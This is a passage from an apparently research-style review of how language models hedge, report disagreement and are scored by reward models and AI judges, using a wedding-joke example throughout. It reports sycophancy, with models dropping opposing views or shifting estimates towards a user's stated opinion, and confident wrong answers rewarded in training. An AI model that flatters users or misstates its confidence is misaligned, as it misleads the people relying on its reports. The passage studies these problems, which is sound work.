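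Models' unprompted hedges aren't much better placed. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A reader could learn something from these hedges, but most wrong answers had none, and about a third of hedged answers were right.

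When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They didn't hedge these wrong answers significantly more often than wrong answers to clear questions. If the best man forgets to mention who will hear the joke, a model may therefore give him advice for the wrong audience without expressing any more doubt than usual.

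Outside the laboratory, users can respond to an uncertain answer by asking for evidence or reasons to support it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Both reactions were generally more common after uncertain wording, and the balance shifted slightly towards requests for support. The study couldn't show whether the wording caused these reactions or whether users made better decisions afterwards.

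### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can also affect readers differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions, half in each language, each with only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

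When the reply began with a strong expression of certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Because the same people answered in both languages, the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness instead of a warning.

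To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on confident replies by how often such replies were wrong in a separate test on exam questions. The result is the chance that someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounded certain, which for GPT-4o was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. It doesn't account for how often the model sounds certain. When GPT-4o had to express a degree of confidence, most of its Japanese expressions were weak, while nearly all of its English ones were moderate or strong. Confident mistakes should therefore reach Japanese readers less often than the comparison suggests, although hedged mistakes are also more dangerous for them than for English readers.

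GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose their words differently, but the findings about readers don't depend on the model. A developer who adjusted a model's hedges so that English readers understood them correctly could still mislead Japanese readers. A figure such as "30 of your guests would take offence" might be understood more consistently across languages than "some people may not love it", though the study tested only words, not figures.

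### How far the results apply to disagreement

The experiments with roads, buses, conformal lists, puzzles and trivia were about uncertain facts. Only the studies of expert disputes gave people information about real disagreement, and they measured accuracy against an agreed answer. How far the other results apply to disagreement depends on what people disagree about.

They apply most directly when experts disagree about a fact. If seven of ten specialists think that a scan shows a tumour, their split is evidence about whether there is one, and a patient can use it much as the road manager uses the chance of ice. The split isn't the same as a 70% chance of a tumour, though, because specialists who learned from the same textbooks may all make the same mistake.

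The wedding guests' reactions are also a fact, and the best man's calculation has the same form as the manager's. But a manager who takes a 30% chance of ice will probably see none, whereas the best man is certain to offend 30 people if 30 of the 100 guests would take offence. Some people who would risk the ice might refuse to offend 30 guests, while others might dismiss those guests as a small minority. The weather experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

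The results are least informative about disputes over values. These disputes have no right answer to score people against, so researchers would need another measure, such as whether people still stand by their choices later.

Like hedges about facts, reports of disagreement should be used selectively, but they belong on questions that divide people rather than on answers that are likely to be wrong. That includes questions where the model is sure how people are split. Finding these questions may be just as hard as finding likely errors. Borgohain and Mariathas could predict which medical cases would divide physicians only slightly better than chance. Reporting disagreement where there is little would make settled questions look contested.

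A model could avoid this problem by giving the figure every time it matters to the decision. "97 in 100" and "55 in 100" show how divided people are without a separate warning, but the figure has to be roughly right. In Meister and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by an average of about 23 points. An error of that size could turn a 70/30 split into 93/7 and lead the best man to tell a joke he would otherwise have cut.

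None of these experiments gave people a choice that affects a real group, told some of them the majority verdict and others how opinion was split, and scored them on how the group reacted. Such an experiment would directly test whether the best man is better off knowing about the 30.

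## Whether tests of helpfulness penalise hedging and balance

Developers mostly measure helpfulness using raters' choices between answers, reward models that predict those choices, and language models acting as judges. They rarely measure whether an answer leads to a better decision. If these methods give lower scores to answers that admit doubt or cover several views, part of the apparent conflict between pluralism and helpfulness comes from the scoring.

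### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

If raters tend to choose answers without hedges during instruction tuning, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower, and the language model learns to hedge less. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this is how models came to sound so confident, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty or say little.

Early evidence that training on human preferences may discourage hedging comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, both long out of date, pretrained models used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", while models trained on human preferences did the reverse.

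The researchers then gave an openly available reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with the start of a reply, such as "I think it's". None of these openings named a city, so the scores couldn't depend on whether the answer was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The reward model scored plain openings 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. Differences in its scores represent the log odds of a rater's choice, so it in effect predicted that raters would prefer the plain opening 99.7% of the time.

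The raters' actual choices were much less lopsided. In the four datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those expressing emphatic certainty.

The two results aren't strictly comparable, because texts in the datasets differed in many ways besides hedging. Some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers. But the size of the gap suggests that a reward model can turn a weak preference into a strong one.

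### Reward models in 2026

The problem persists in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones that perform close to the best available. The test used questions with known answers, including school maths and general knowledge. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is…") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

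They argue that a good reward model should rank the versions in this order:

1. Correct and direct
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

All five reward models generally rated wrong answers stated flatly above the same answers with a hedge, even though the hedge is an improvement because it warns the reader. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the hedged version won between 0.7% and 38.9% of the time. In the other, it won 62.6% of the time.

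Hedging a correct answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them:

1. They wrote a set of answers in both versions, hedged and direct.
2. They ran each version through the reward model and recorded its internal state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score.
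3. They averaged the states for the hedged answers, did the same for the direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the direction in which a hedge moves the state.
4. For each new answer, they measured how far the state extends in that direction and subtracted that part.
5. The reward model calculated its score from what remained.

Step 4 replaces the state h with h − (p·h)p, where p is the direction scaled to length 1. Suppose a state had only two numbers, (4, 3) for a hedged answer and (1, 3) for its direct version. These differ only in the first number, so p is (1, 0). The correction changes both states to (0, 3), so the two versions get the same score. Real states contain far more numbers, and a hedge can affect them in several ways, so some difference in score usually remains.

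| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged (percentage points) | Loss after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

A negative loss means that hedging the correct answer slightly raised accuracy. The older model started with the smallest loss, but it had little accuracy to lose, at least in maths, where it did no better than guessing.

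The correction almost eliminated the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong.

But the correction also made the models penalise needless hedges less often. On maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had judged correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer every time before the correction, but only 59.9% of the time afterwards.

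In another experiment, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and checked whether the reward models scored higher confidence more highly when they were right. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while a half-strength version left it at 0.353, so the full correction removed some useful information along with the bias.

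The study didn't train a chatbot on scores corrected for hedging, so we don't know whether a chatbot trained that way would learn to hedge in the right places. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did train language models with an edited reward model. Their method reduces the influence of several surface features, including length and confidence, and selects which ones to correct for each new dataset. The trained models were less wordy and less flattering. An AI judge rated their quality about the same but didn't assess their hedging.

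### AI judges

Language models that judge answers can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct replies when they were plain, but only 47.8% when they were hedged. The much larger Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8% of the plain replies and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Hedges didn't sway people who marked the replies for correctness.

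These judges are old, and the effect was smaller in larger models. But researchers still use AI judges to measure helpfulness. AlpacaEval 2 relies on one, and the Spectrum-tuned models did far worse on that test than the instruction-tuned ones. A bias against hedges might explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it, since the Spectrum-tuned models were also much worse at following exact instructions.

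### Answers that people rate differently

These experiments tested hedges, which express the speaker's own doubt, so they don't show how reward models treat disagreement between people. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges.

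The scores tracked people's ratings less well for answers with similar average ratings and for answers that people disagreed about. Part of the first result is unavoidable. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so even a perfect judge would struggle to match the order of answers that all average between 3.4 and 3.6. Averages are also less reliable when people disagree strongly, which may explain some of the second result.

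Jiang and colleagues also object that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally. Suppose guests like two opening lines for the best man's speech equally, but a reward model scores one of them half a point higher. Training on that score would push a model towards using the higher-scoring line every time.

The study doesn't show that reward models or judges penalise balanced answers. More than half of the prompts in the collection it drew on asked for creative content, such as a metaphor about time, and people can disagree about a metaphor even if it takes no position.

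### How pooled choices lose the minority

A reward model can predict exactly how raters split and still train an AI model to ignore the minority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose "keep the joke" over "cut it". The reward model should then score "keep the joke" ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405 higher. That gap reflects the split, but training on the scores pushes the AI model towards answering "keep the joke" every time.

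How far it goes depends on the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, whose strength Fu and colleagues write as τ. The best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/τ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the model started at 50/50, the odds of "keep it" become 1.5^(1/τ) to 1:

| Strength of the penalty (τ) | How often the trained model says "keep it" |
|---|---|
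| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0 | 100% |

Pooling also hides who disagreed. The gap is 0.405 whether 60 raters would always say "keep it" and 40 would always say "cut it", or every rater is torn and says "keep it" 60% of the time. Only the first group contains a minority with a settled view, but a reward model trained on single choices without raters' names would learn the same gap from both groups.

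Choices don't record how strongly people feel either, and this can count against balanced answers. In Stray and colleagues' political study, people's average approval was 0.745 for an answer on their own side, 0.685 for a balanced one and 0.475 for one on the other side. If 60 of 100 raters are on one side, and each rater's approval matches these averages, the answer that takes the majority's side averages only 0.637, which is lower than the balanced answer's 0.685. But if the same raters have to choose between the two answers, the balanced one loses 60 to 40, even though the 40 who pick it have a much stronger preference than the 60 who don't. A developer would therefore conclude that people want balance if it collected ratings, but that they want a model that takes sides if it collected choices.

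Real raters vary more than those in this example, and its numbers come from deliberately divisive political questions. But it shows that a balanced answer can lose even when no rater dislikes it.

### A changed test of coverage

Tests designed to measure pluralism can also favour one-sided answers. OvertonBench asked people to rate how well an answer represented their perspective. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted a person's rating from their written opinion and their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from assuming that people would give each answer their average rating for the others. It was better at ranking models, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the human results.

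Fu and colleagues changed the judging prompt because the original often favoured answers with a single stance. Under the original prompt, the judge assessed whether the whole response would represent one user. They instead told the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the user's view, and not to mark an answer down simply for including others.

The change is reasonable for measuring Overton pluralism, which only requires an answer to include each view. An answer that covers five guests' opinions of the joke can't also read as if each guest had written it. The new prompt also discourages long lists to some extent, because a view that is "diluted, buried, or not central" earns only 3 out of 5, which is below the threshold for coverage.

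But the new prompt measures something different, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone whose view gets one sentence among nine others may not feel represented. The earlier comparison with human ratings doesn't validate the new version, which also uses a different judge and gives it less information about each person. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automatic judges' ratings against people's, particularly on perspectives the judge may have learned little about.

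The change is fair for comparing models under the same prompt, though it favours the kind of answer that Fu and colleagues trained their models to give. The new scores can't fairly be compared with the 0.35 to 0.41 that people gave models, so a model that scores 0.43 under the new prompt hasn't necessarily done better.

Another option is a test that doesn't measure whether people feel represented. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written answers into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. It found that coverage fell when the user revealed their beliefs.

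The choice of test can affect which models look most balanced. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their human results with an earlier study of perceived political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that both covered. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. But o4-mini, which had the highest coverage, ranked as the second most slanted model in the other study. A developer who optimised for one measure might therefore do worse on the other.

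### When raters are right to dislike a hedge

Raters may have good reason to give hedged answers lower scores. "It might be all right, but it's hard to tell" gives the person asking nothing to use. If a model attaches the same hedge to right and wrong answers equally often, the hedge doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust. It also takes time to read and may make people doubt a correct answer.

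Fein and colleagues' ranking puts a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one. By that ranking, a reward model that prefers the direct version is mistaken only when the answer is wrong. The counts from the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined don't distinguish hedges on right answers from hedges on wrong ones.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests a way to find biases that a reward model didn't get from its raters. The method looks for cases where the reward model contradicts a clear human choice, and proposes a feature of the answers that might explain the mistake. It then tests that explanation by rewriting the answers in both directions, for example by adding a hedge to one and removing it from another, and checking whether the scores change as expected. But the method treats the raters' choice as correct, so it can't reveal a bias that the raters have.

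Testing whether raters are biased against hedging would require varying how informative the hedges are. One group could see answers with hedges mostly on the mistakes, while another saw the same answers with hedges placed at random. Both groups would learn which answers were wrong as they went along, then choose between hedged and direct versions of new ones. Raters who judge hedges by how informative they are would come to value them in the first group and reject them in the second. Raters biased against hedging would dislike the hedges equally in both groups.

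To test answers that report disagreement, the researchers could ask raters to compare a bare recommendation with one that adds a vague warning and one that adds an accurate figure, such as "30 of your guests would take offence". Other people would make decisions using each version, and the researchers would score the results. If raters preferred the bare recommendation even when the figure led to better decisions, training on their choices would make the model less useful. If they rejected the figure only when it couldn't have changed the decision, developers would have no reason to correct for their preference.

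## Answers that recommend one option and report the disagreement

A single answer can contain both a recommendation and the figure behind it. Suppose the best man's joke is about the groom's divorce, and the model estimates that 70 of the 100 guests would find it fine and 30 would take offence. It could answer him in any of these ways:

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Majority verdict | "Your guests would find it fine." |
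| Balanced list | "Some guests will laugh, because the groom jokes about his divorce himself. Others will think it's cruel to bring it up in front of the bride's parents." |
| Vague hedge | "It might be all right, but it's hard to tell with a joke like this." |
| Recommendation with the split | "I'd cut it. My guess is that about 30 of your 100 guests would take offence, mostly on the bride's side. I'm assuming you'd give up five laughs to avoid offending one person. If you'd only give up two, or you think fewer than 15 people would mind, keep it." |

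With the majority verdict, he can only trust the model. He will probably keep the joke, without any warning about the 30 guests. The vague hedge is no better, because he can't learn from it what makes the joke risky or how to find out more.

The balanced list at least gives him reasons. If the bride's parents are the problem, he could ask them first, or save the joke for later in the evening. But he can't tell whether "others" means three guests or 60.

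The last answer recommends cutting the joke and includes the assumptions behind that advice, which he can dispute: how many guests would object, who they are, and how much he minds offending them. If he knows that the bride's family loves jokes like this, he can lower the estimate of how many would object and see that the advice changes, without asking again. If he is short of time, he can stop reading after "I'd cut it", which is a good reason to put the recommendation first.

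This combined answer also has drawbacks. It is 50 words long, compared with six for the majority verdict, and few people giving a speech think about how many laughs they would trade for one offended guest. "Keep it if you don't mind upsetting a few relatives" sounds more natural, but he would have to guess how many "a few" is.

Recommending one option also suits only questions where the user has to act. If someone asks whether the death penalty is wrong, a recommendation might just sway their opinion, as ChatGPT's early advice on the trolley problem did.

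### What OpenAI tells its models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow, covers hedging, opinions and contested topics in detail. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Users and developers can override many of the *Model Spec*'s rules, including those on hedging. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet follow the document fully.

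OpenAI asks its models to be direct in several rules. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues proposed the same order for reward models, but without the "no answer" option. OpenAI also wants a plain answer when there is no real moral ambiguity. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and OpenAI counts a reply about "many differing perspectives" as a violation.

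OpenAI asks its models to be reticent on political questions. Its sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side a paragraph and doesn't choose between them. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinion and offer to set out the arguments. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the main idea from an earlier version of the rulebook as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

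The best man's question falls between the questions about tall athletes and tax policy. The closest example in the Model Spec is about whether to adopt a dog from a shelter or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer gives the advantages of each, then suggests adoption for someone who wants to help a dog in need and a breeder for someone with specific requirements, such as a hypoallergenic breed. The rejected answer recommends adoption, largely on ethical grounds. Like the combined answer, the approved answer covers what would change the choice, but it doesn't recommend either option overall.

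OpenAI says it objects to the rejected answer's moralising tone, so the example doesn't clearly forbid "I'd cut it". That wording also fits another OpenAI rule, which says that when a user asks for the model's opinion, the model should present its answer as subjective instead of uncertain. "I'd cut it" does this, while "I'm not sure, but maybe cut it" makes a judgment sound like something the model doesn't know.

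In one approved example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model replies that it flipped an imaginary coin, which landed on yes. The reply is decisive and a harmless way out of an argument, but it is useless as advice, because the best man would have no reason to follow it if he got the same reply.

OpenAI also tells models not to give percentages for their own uncertainty unless someone asks. This fits poorly with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people like advice that states the chances. But "about 30 of your guests would take offence" describes the guests rather than the model's uncertainty, so the rule doesn't obviously apply to it. When a model is unsure of a quantity, OpenAI asks for round numbers, words such as "about", or a range. In its example, a model may say that "over 100" or "100-150" large species died out in the last ice age, but not that 127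 did. By that standard, a model may say "about 30 guests" but should give an exact figure such as 31 only if somebody has counted.

Two rules from OpenAI also support reporting the split. One is a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and the same test works for disagreement. The other treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. A model comes close to that if it estimates that 30 guests would object but writes only "Your guests would find it fine."

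Models follow such rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with language models as judges. GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 79%. OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice.

### Putting an estimate into words

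An answer that recommends one option and reports the disagreement needs an estimate of how opinion is split. Asking a model to state percentages generally works better than sampling its answers, although in Meister and colleagues' tests GPT-4's stated figures were off by about 23 points on average. Even when a model has the right figure, it can describe the split inaccurately in words.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this with nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions of how likely an event was, such as a flood, cancer or a good restaurant meal. The predictions were scattered around a central value, and the researchers varied that value and the amount of scatter. The models then chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain",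 and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

The models usually chose the same phrase when they were given the same numbers again, but stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher numbers, especially when the models had to describe certainty. Changing only the setting could also change the phrase. Giving the models the central value and a measure of the spread, instead of having them work these out, reduced the effect of the setting, but stronger phrases still didn't reliably go with higher numbers.

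The test of certainty may have been too strict, because it penalised models that used only a few of the seven phrases even though none of the predictions was very uncertain. For an event with a likelihood of 75%, the standard deviation ranged from 1.4 percentage points in the most certain predictions to about 6 in the least certain, so a model could reasonably use "highly certain" for all of them.

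The weaker results on certainty matter for the wedding because the model has to express both how the guests divide and how certain that estimate is. It can give the division as a number, such as "about 30 in 100", which avoids having to decide whether 30% counts as "unlikely". It still has to express the certainty in words or as a range, such as "between 20 and 40".

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

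Researchers have developed a way to check whether a model sounds as sure as it is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split an answer into separate claims and gave each claim two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 fresh answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. The formula is:

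Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the model writes "30 guests would take offence, so cut the joke". Both claims sound firm, with a decisiveness of 0.9. When the researchers ask again, only half of the new answers agree with the figure of 30, but 95% agree with cutting the joke. Faithfulness is then 1 − (0.4 + 0.05)/2 = 0.775. If the model instead writes "my guess is about 30" and this lowers the first claim's decisiveness to 0.5, faithfulness rises to 1 − (0 + 0.05)/2 = 0.975.

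A model can therefore give firm advice even when it is unsure of the figure. Under the model's assumption about laughs and offence, the best man should cut the joke if more than 16 guests would object, so the recommendation is the same for any estimate between 20 and 45.

Yona and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini models from 2024 answered factual questions without hedging, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. When the researchers asked the models to hedge where they were unsure, the best result was 0.70 on an adjusted score where always sounding certain earns 0.5. The models still hedged some answers they were confident about and failed to hedge some they were unsure about.

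Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, got better results without any training. They had one language model write instructions encouraging another to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer, and placed these at the start of the conversation. Across 14 models and 10 sets of questions, this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the new answers to a baseline's in 83% of comparisons. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also mention Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains the model for the same purpose.

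These methods don't make the estimate accurate. A model that answers "about 30" all 20 times gets the top faithfulness score for stating it firmly, even if the true number is 10. Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can reduce faithfulness, so a developer who wants both has to measure them separately.

Applying the score to the wrong claim would also confuse disagreement with doubt. A model with distributional pluralism might answer "fine" 70% of the time because 70% of guests would. The score would then give "fine" a confidence of 0.7 and favour "It's probably fine", although the model may be certain that the guests are split. Yona and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out ambiguous questions. For the wedding, a developer should score the recommendation and the claim that guests are split, not any single guest's verdict.

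### Training for a neutral point of view

Another method trains models to report each side fairly. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim et al., 2025) adapts Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which writers should describe disputes without taking part in them. Four writers produced 300 questions and answers on controversial topics, making some answers neutral and others deliberately one-sided. Three to five people scored each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5.

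The researchers used this small collection for reinforcement learning that adjusts only a small part of the model. The strongest alternative method produced neutral answers 97.06% of the time, and the new method did so 99.08% of the time. Quality improved much more. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share that avoided oversimplification rose from 68.74% to 91.43%. The model did equally well on 30 topics outside the training data.

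This training would help the model report what people think in the middle of the combined answer, but it discourages the recommendation at the start. It also may not teach models to report numbers. Under Wikipedia's policy, writers should show how much support each view has. Yet one answer about the US drinking age scored 4 out of 5 while explaining only what "people" on each side think. A best man who got an answer in that style would not know how many guests were on each side.

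Hoffmann and colleagues left open where a model should get the views it reports. They also excluded topics with a scientific consensus and gave scientific evidence no priority over widespread moral or emotional arguments. Those choices suit a dispute about the drinking age, but a developer who used the same reward for medical questions would risk creating false balance.

As with Fu and colleagues' reward for coverage, a developer would have to reward good recommendations separately.

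### Asking first or stating an assumption

A model can learn the user's priorities by asking one question before it answers, such as "How much would it bother you if some guests were upset?" OpenAI tells its models to weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm a wrong assumption could do, and usually to attempt an answer first. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, say so, and invite a correction. But if a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should ask about him, because a generic card would be of little use.

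The combined answer states its assumption, "I'm assuming you'd give up five laughs to avoid offending one person," and then makes its recommendation. The best man can correct the assumption if it's wrong, and otherwise he has his answer straight away. Asking a question first is better when the missing fact would change almost everything, such as whether the joke is for the wedding or the stag party.

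### Figures with no source

The best man might mistake "about 30 of your 100 guests" for a poll result, but the number is only a guess based on what he has told the model and what the model has learned about people in general.

The model can reduce this risk by giving the basis for its estimate, as in "my guess, from what you've said about the two families". It can also rely more on the threshold, as in "keep it if you think fewer than 15 people would mind", which depends on how much he minds giving offence and doesn't require the model to know anything about the guests. He may be better than any model at judging whether 15 people would object, so a model with no good estimate could give him the threshold alone.

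A percentage also means little without a named group. "70% of people would find this fine" might describe Americans, internet users or the people who happened to answer a survey. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about the tests researchers use. A test based on one country's online platform can still be useful, but its makers have to name the population and record who judged each view reasonable, because the choice of judges determines whose range of views the test measures.

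A question about how to discipline a child has no group as obvious as the guests at the wedding. Parents in the user's country, child psychologists and the user's own relatives might all divide differently, so if a model picks one group without naming it, the user can't tell whose disagreement the answer reports.

### When the user reveals an opinion

A model may also change its account of other people's opinions to suit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* presents a test for this, PLURALEVAL. Mundada, Surana and colleagues collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions about economics, politics and personal disputes. They grouped similar opinions from the comments, added up the votes for each group, and asked models to list opinions that people might hold.

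When the prompt included the user's own belief, the lists left out more of the opposing views. This is a serious failure because the prompt asked for a range of opinions.

The researchers also asked models which of two opinions was more popular. In one version of this test, which used personal disputes, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time when the user gave no opinion and 71.2% when the user did. This may be the more worrying result for the combined answer. If the best man says he loves the joke and the model's estimate of how many guests would find it fine rises from 70 to 85, the advice changes from "cut it" to "keep it". The answer would still include a figure for the objectors, so he would have no reason to suspect it. The researchers didn't ask for percentages, so the size of any such shift is unknown.

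The measurements are approximate because a language model decided whether each list covered an opinion. It agreed with people on 80 of 100 examples, and in most of the others it counted an opinion as covered when the list only came close. Reddit votes also reflect what Reddit's users reward, which may differ from what most people think. The researchers told their peer reviewers they would describe the results as specific to Reddit.

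Measuring a model across all its users can hide this problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can cover many views across a population and still agree with each person it talks to. If it agrees with both the best man and the bride's mother about the joke, its answers include both views, but neither person learns that anyone disagrees.

A good way to check for flattery is to describe the same situation to a model from opposite sides. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with personal disputes, where a model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is flattering at least one of them. The training method it proposes made this mistake least often of the methods compared, and made the opposite mistake of blaming both parties about as often. A developer could test the combined answer the same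 way by asking about the joke once as the best man and once as the bride's mother. The recommendation might reasonably differ if the two care about different things, but the estimate of how many guests would object should stay the same.

OpenAI's rules forbid a model to change its stance just to agree with the user, but they leave some room for error. In one approved example, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear about both sides, and the model promises to frame things from the user's perspective from then on. A user is entitled to ask for that framing, but the model should still not change its figures.

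### The missing comparison

Joslyn and LeClerc's road experiment comes closest to testing the combined answer. People made the best decisions when they had both advice and the probability of freezing, but the experiment did not involve disagreement. Stray and colleagues measured approval of balanced answers but did not ask anyone to make a decision. None of the experiments on forecasts, chatbots or political answers compared all four forms of answer on both approval and decision quality.

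A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. An audience of 100 people privately marks each of 40 jokes as fine or offensive, so the researchers know the true split.
2. Other participants, the speakers, decide which jokes to keep. For each joke they keep, they gain 1 point per person who finds it fine and lose a set number per person who takes offence. The loss is 2 points for some speakers, 5 for others and 20 for the rest, and the speakers know their own figure.
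3. The researchers randomly give each speaker one of the four forms of answer, a bare recommendation, or no advice. Every recommendation assumes a loss of 5 points.
4. The speakers rate the advice before they learn how the audience reacted, and again afterwards.
5. The researchers compare the speakers' points, and count how often they followed recommendations that were right for them and rejected those that were wrong.

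The bare recommendation is there to separate the effect of knowing the split from the effect of being told what to do. Speakers have different payoffs, so the recommendation is sometimes wrong for them. At 70/30 the recommendation is "cut it", but a speaker who loses only 2 points per offended person would gain 70 − 60 = 10 points by keeping the joke. At 90/10 the recommendation is "keep it", but a speaker who loses 20 points per offended person would end up with 90 − 200 = −110 points. Speakers can notice these errors if they know the split, but not from the recommendation alone.

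Some of the combined answers should use the true split and others a real model's estimates, because an experiment with only true figures would test an assistant more accurate than any that exists. Some speakers should also tell the model their opinion of each joke before it estimates the split, to test whether its estimates move towards that opinion.

The researchers would need about 390 speakers for each version, or roughly 2,400 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. They would need more speakers if they also varied the source of the figures.

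The combined answer would fail if speakers who saw it earned fewer points than those who saw only a recommendation. That could happen if they dismissed 30 objectors as a small minority or relied on bad estimates. If speakers earned more points with the combined answer but rated the advice lower, developers who train on ratings would teach their models to leave out the figure that helped. The second round of ratings would show whether speakers change their minds after seeing how the audience reacted.
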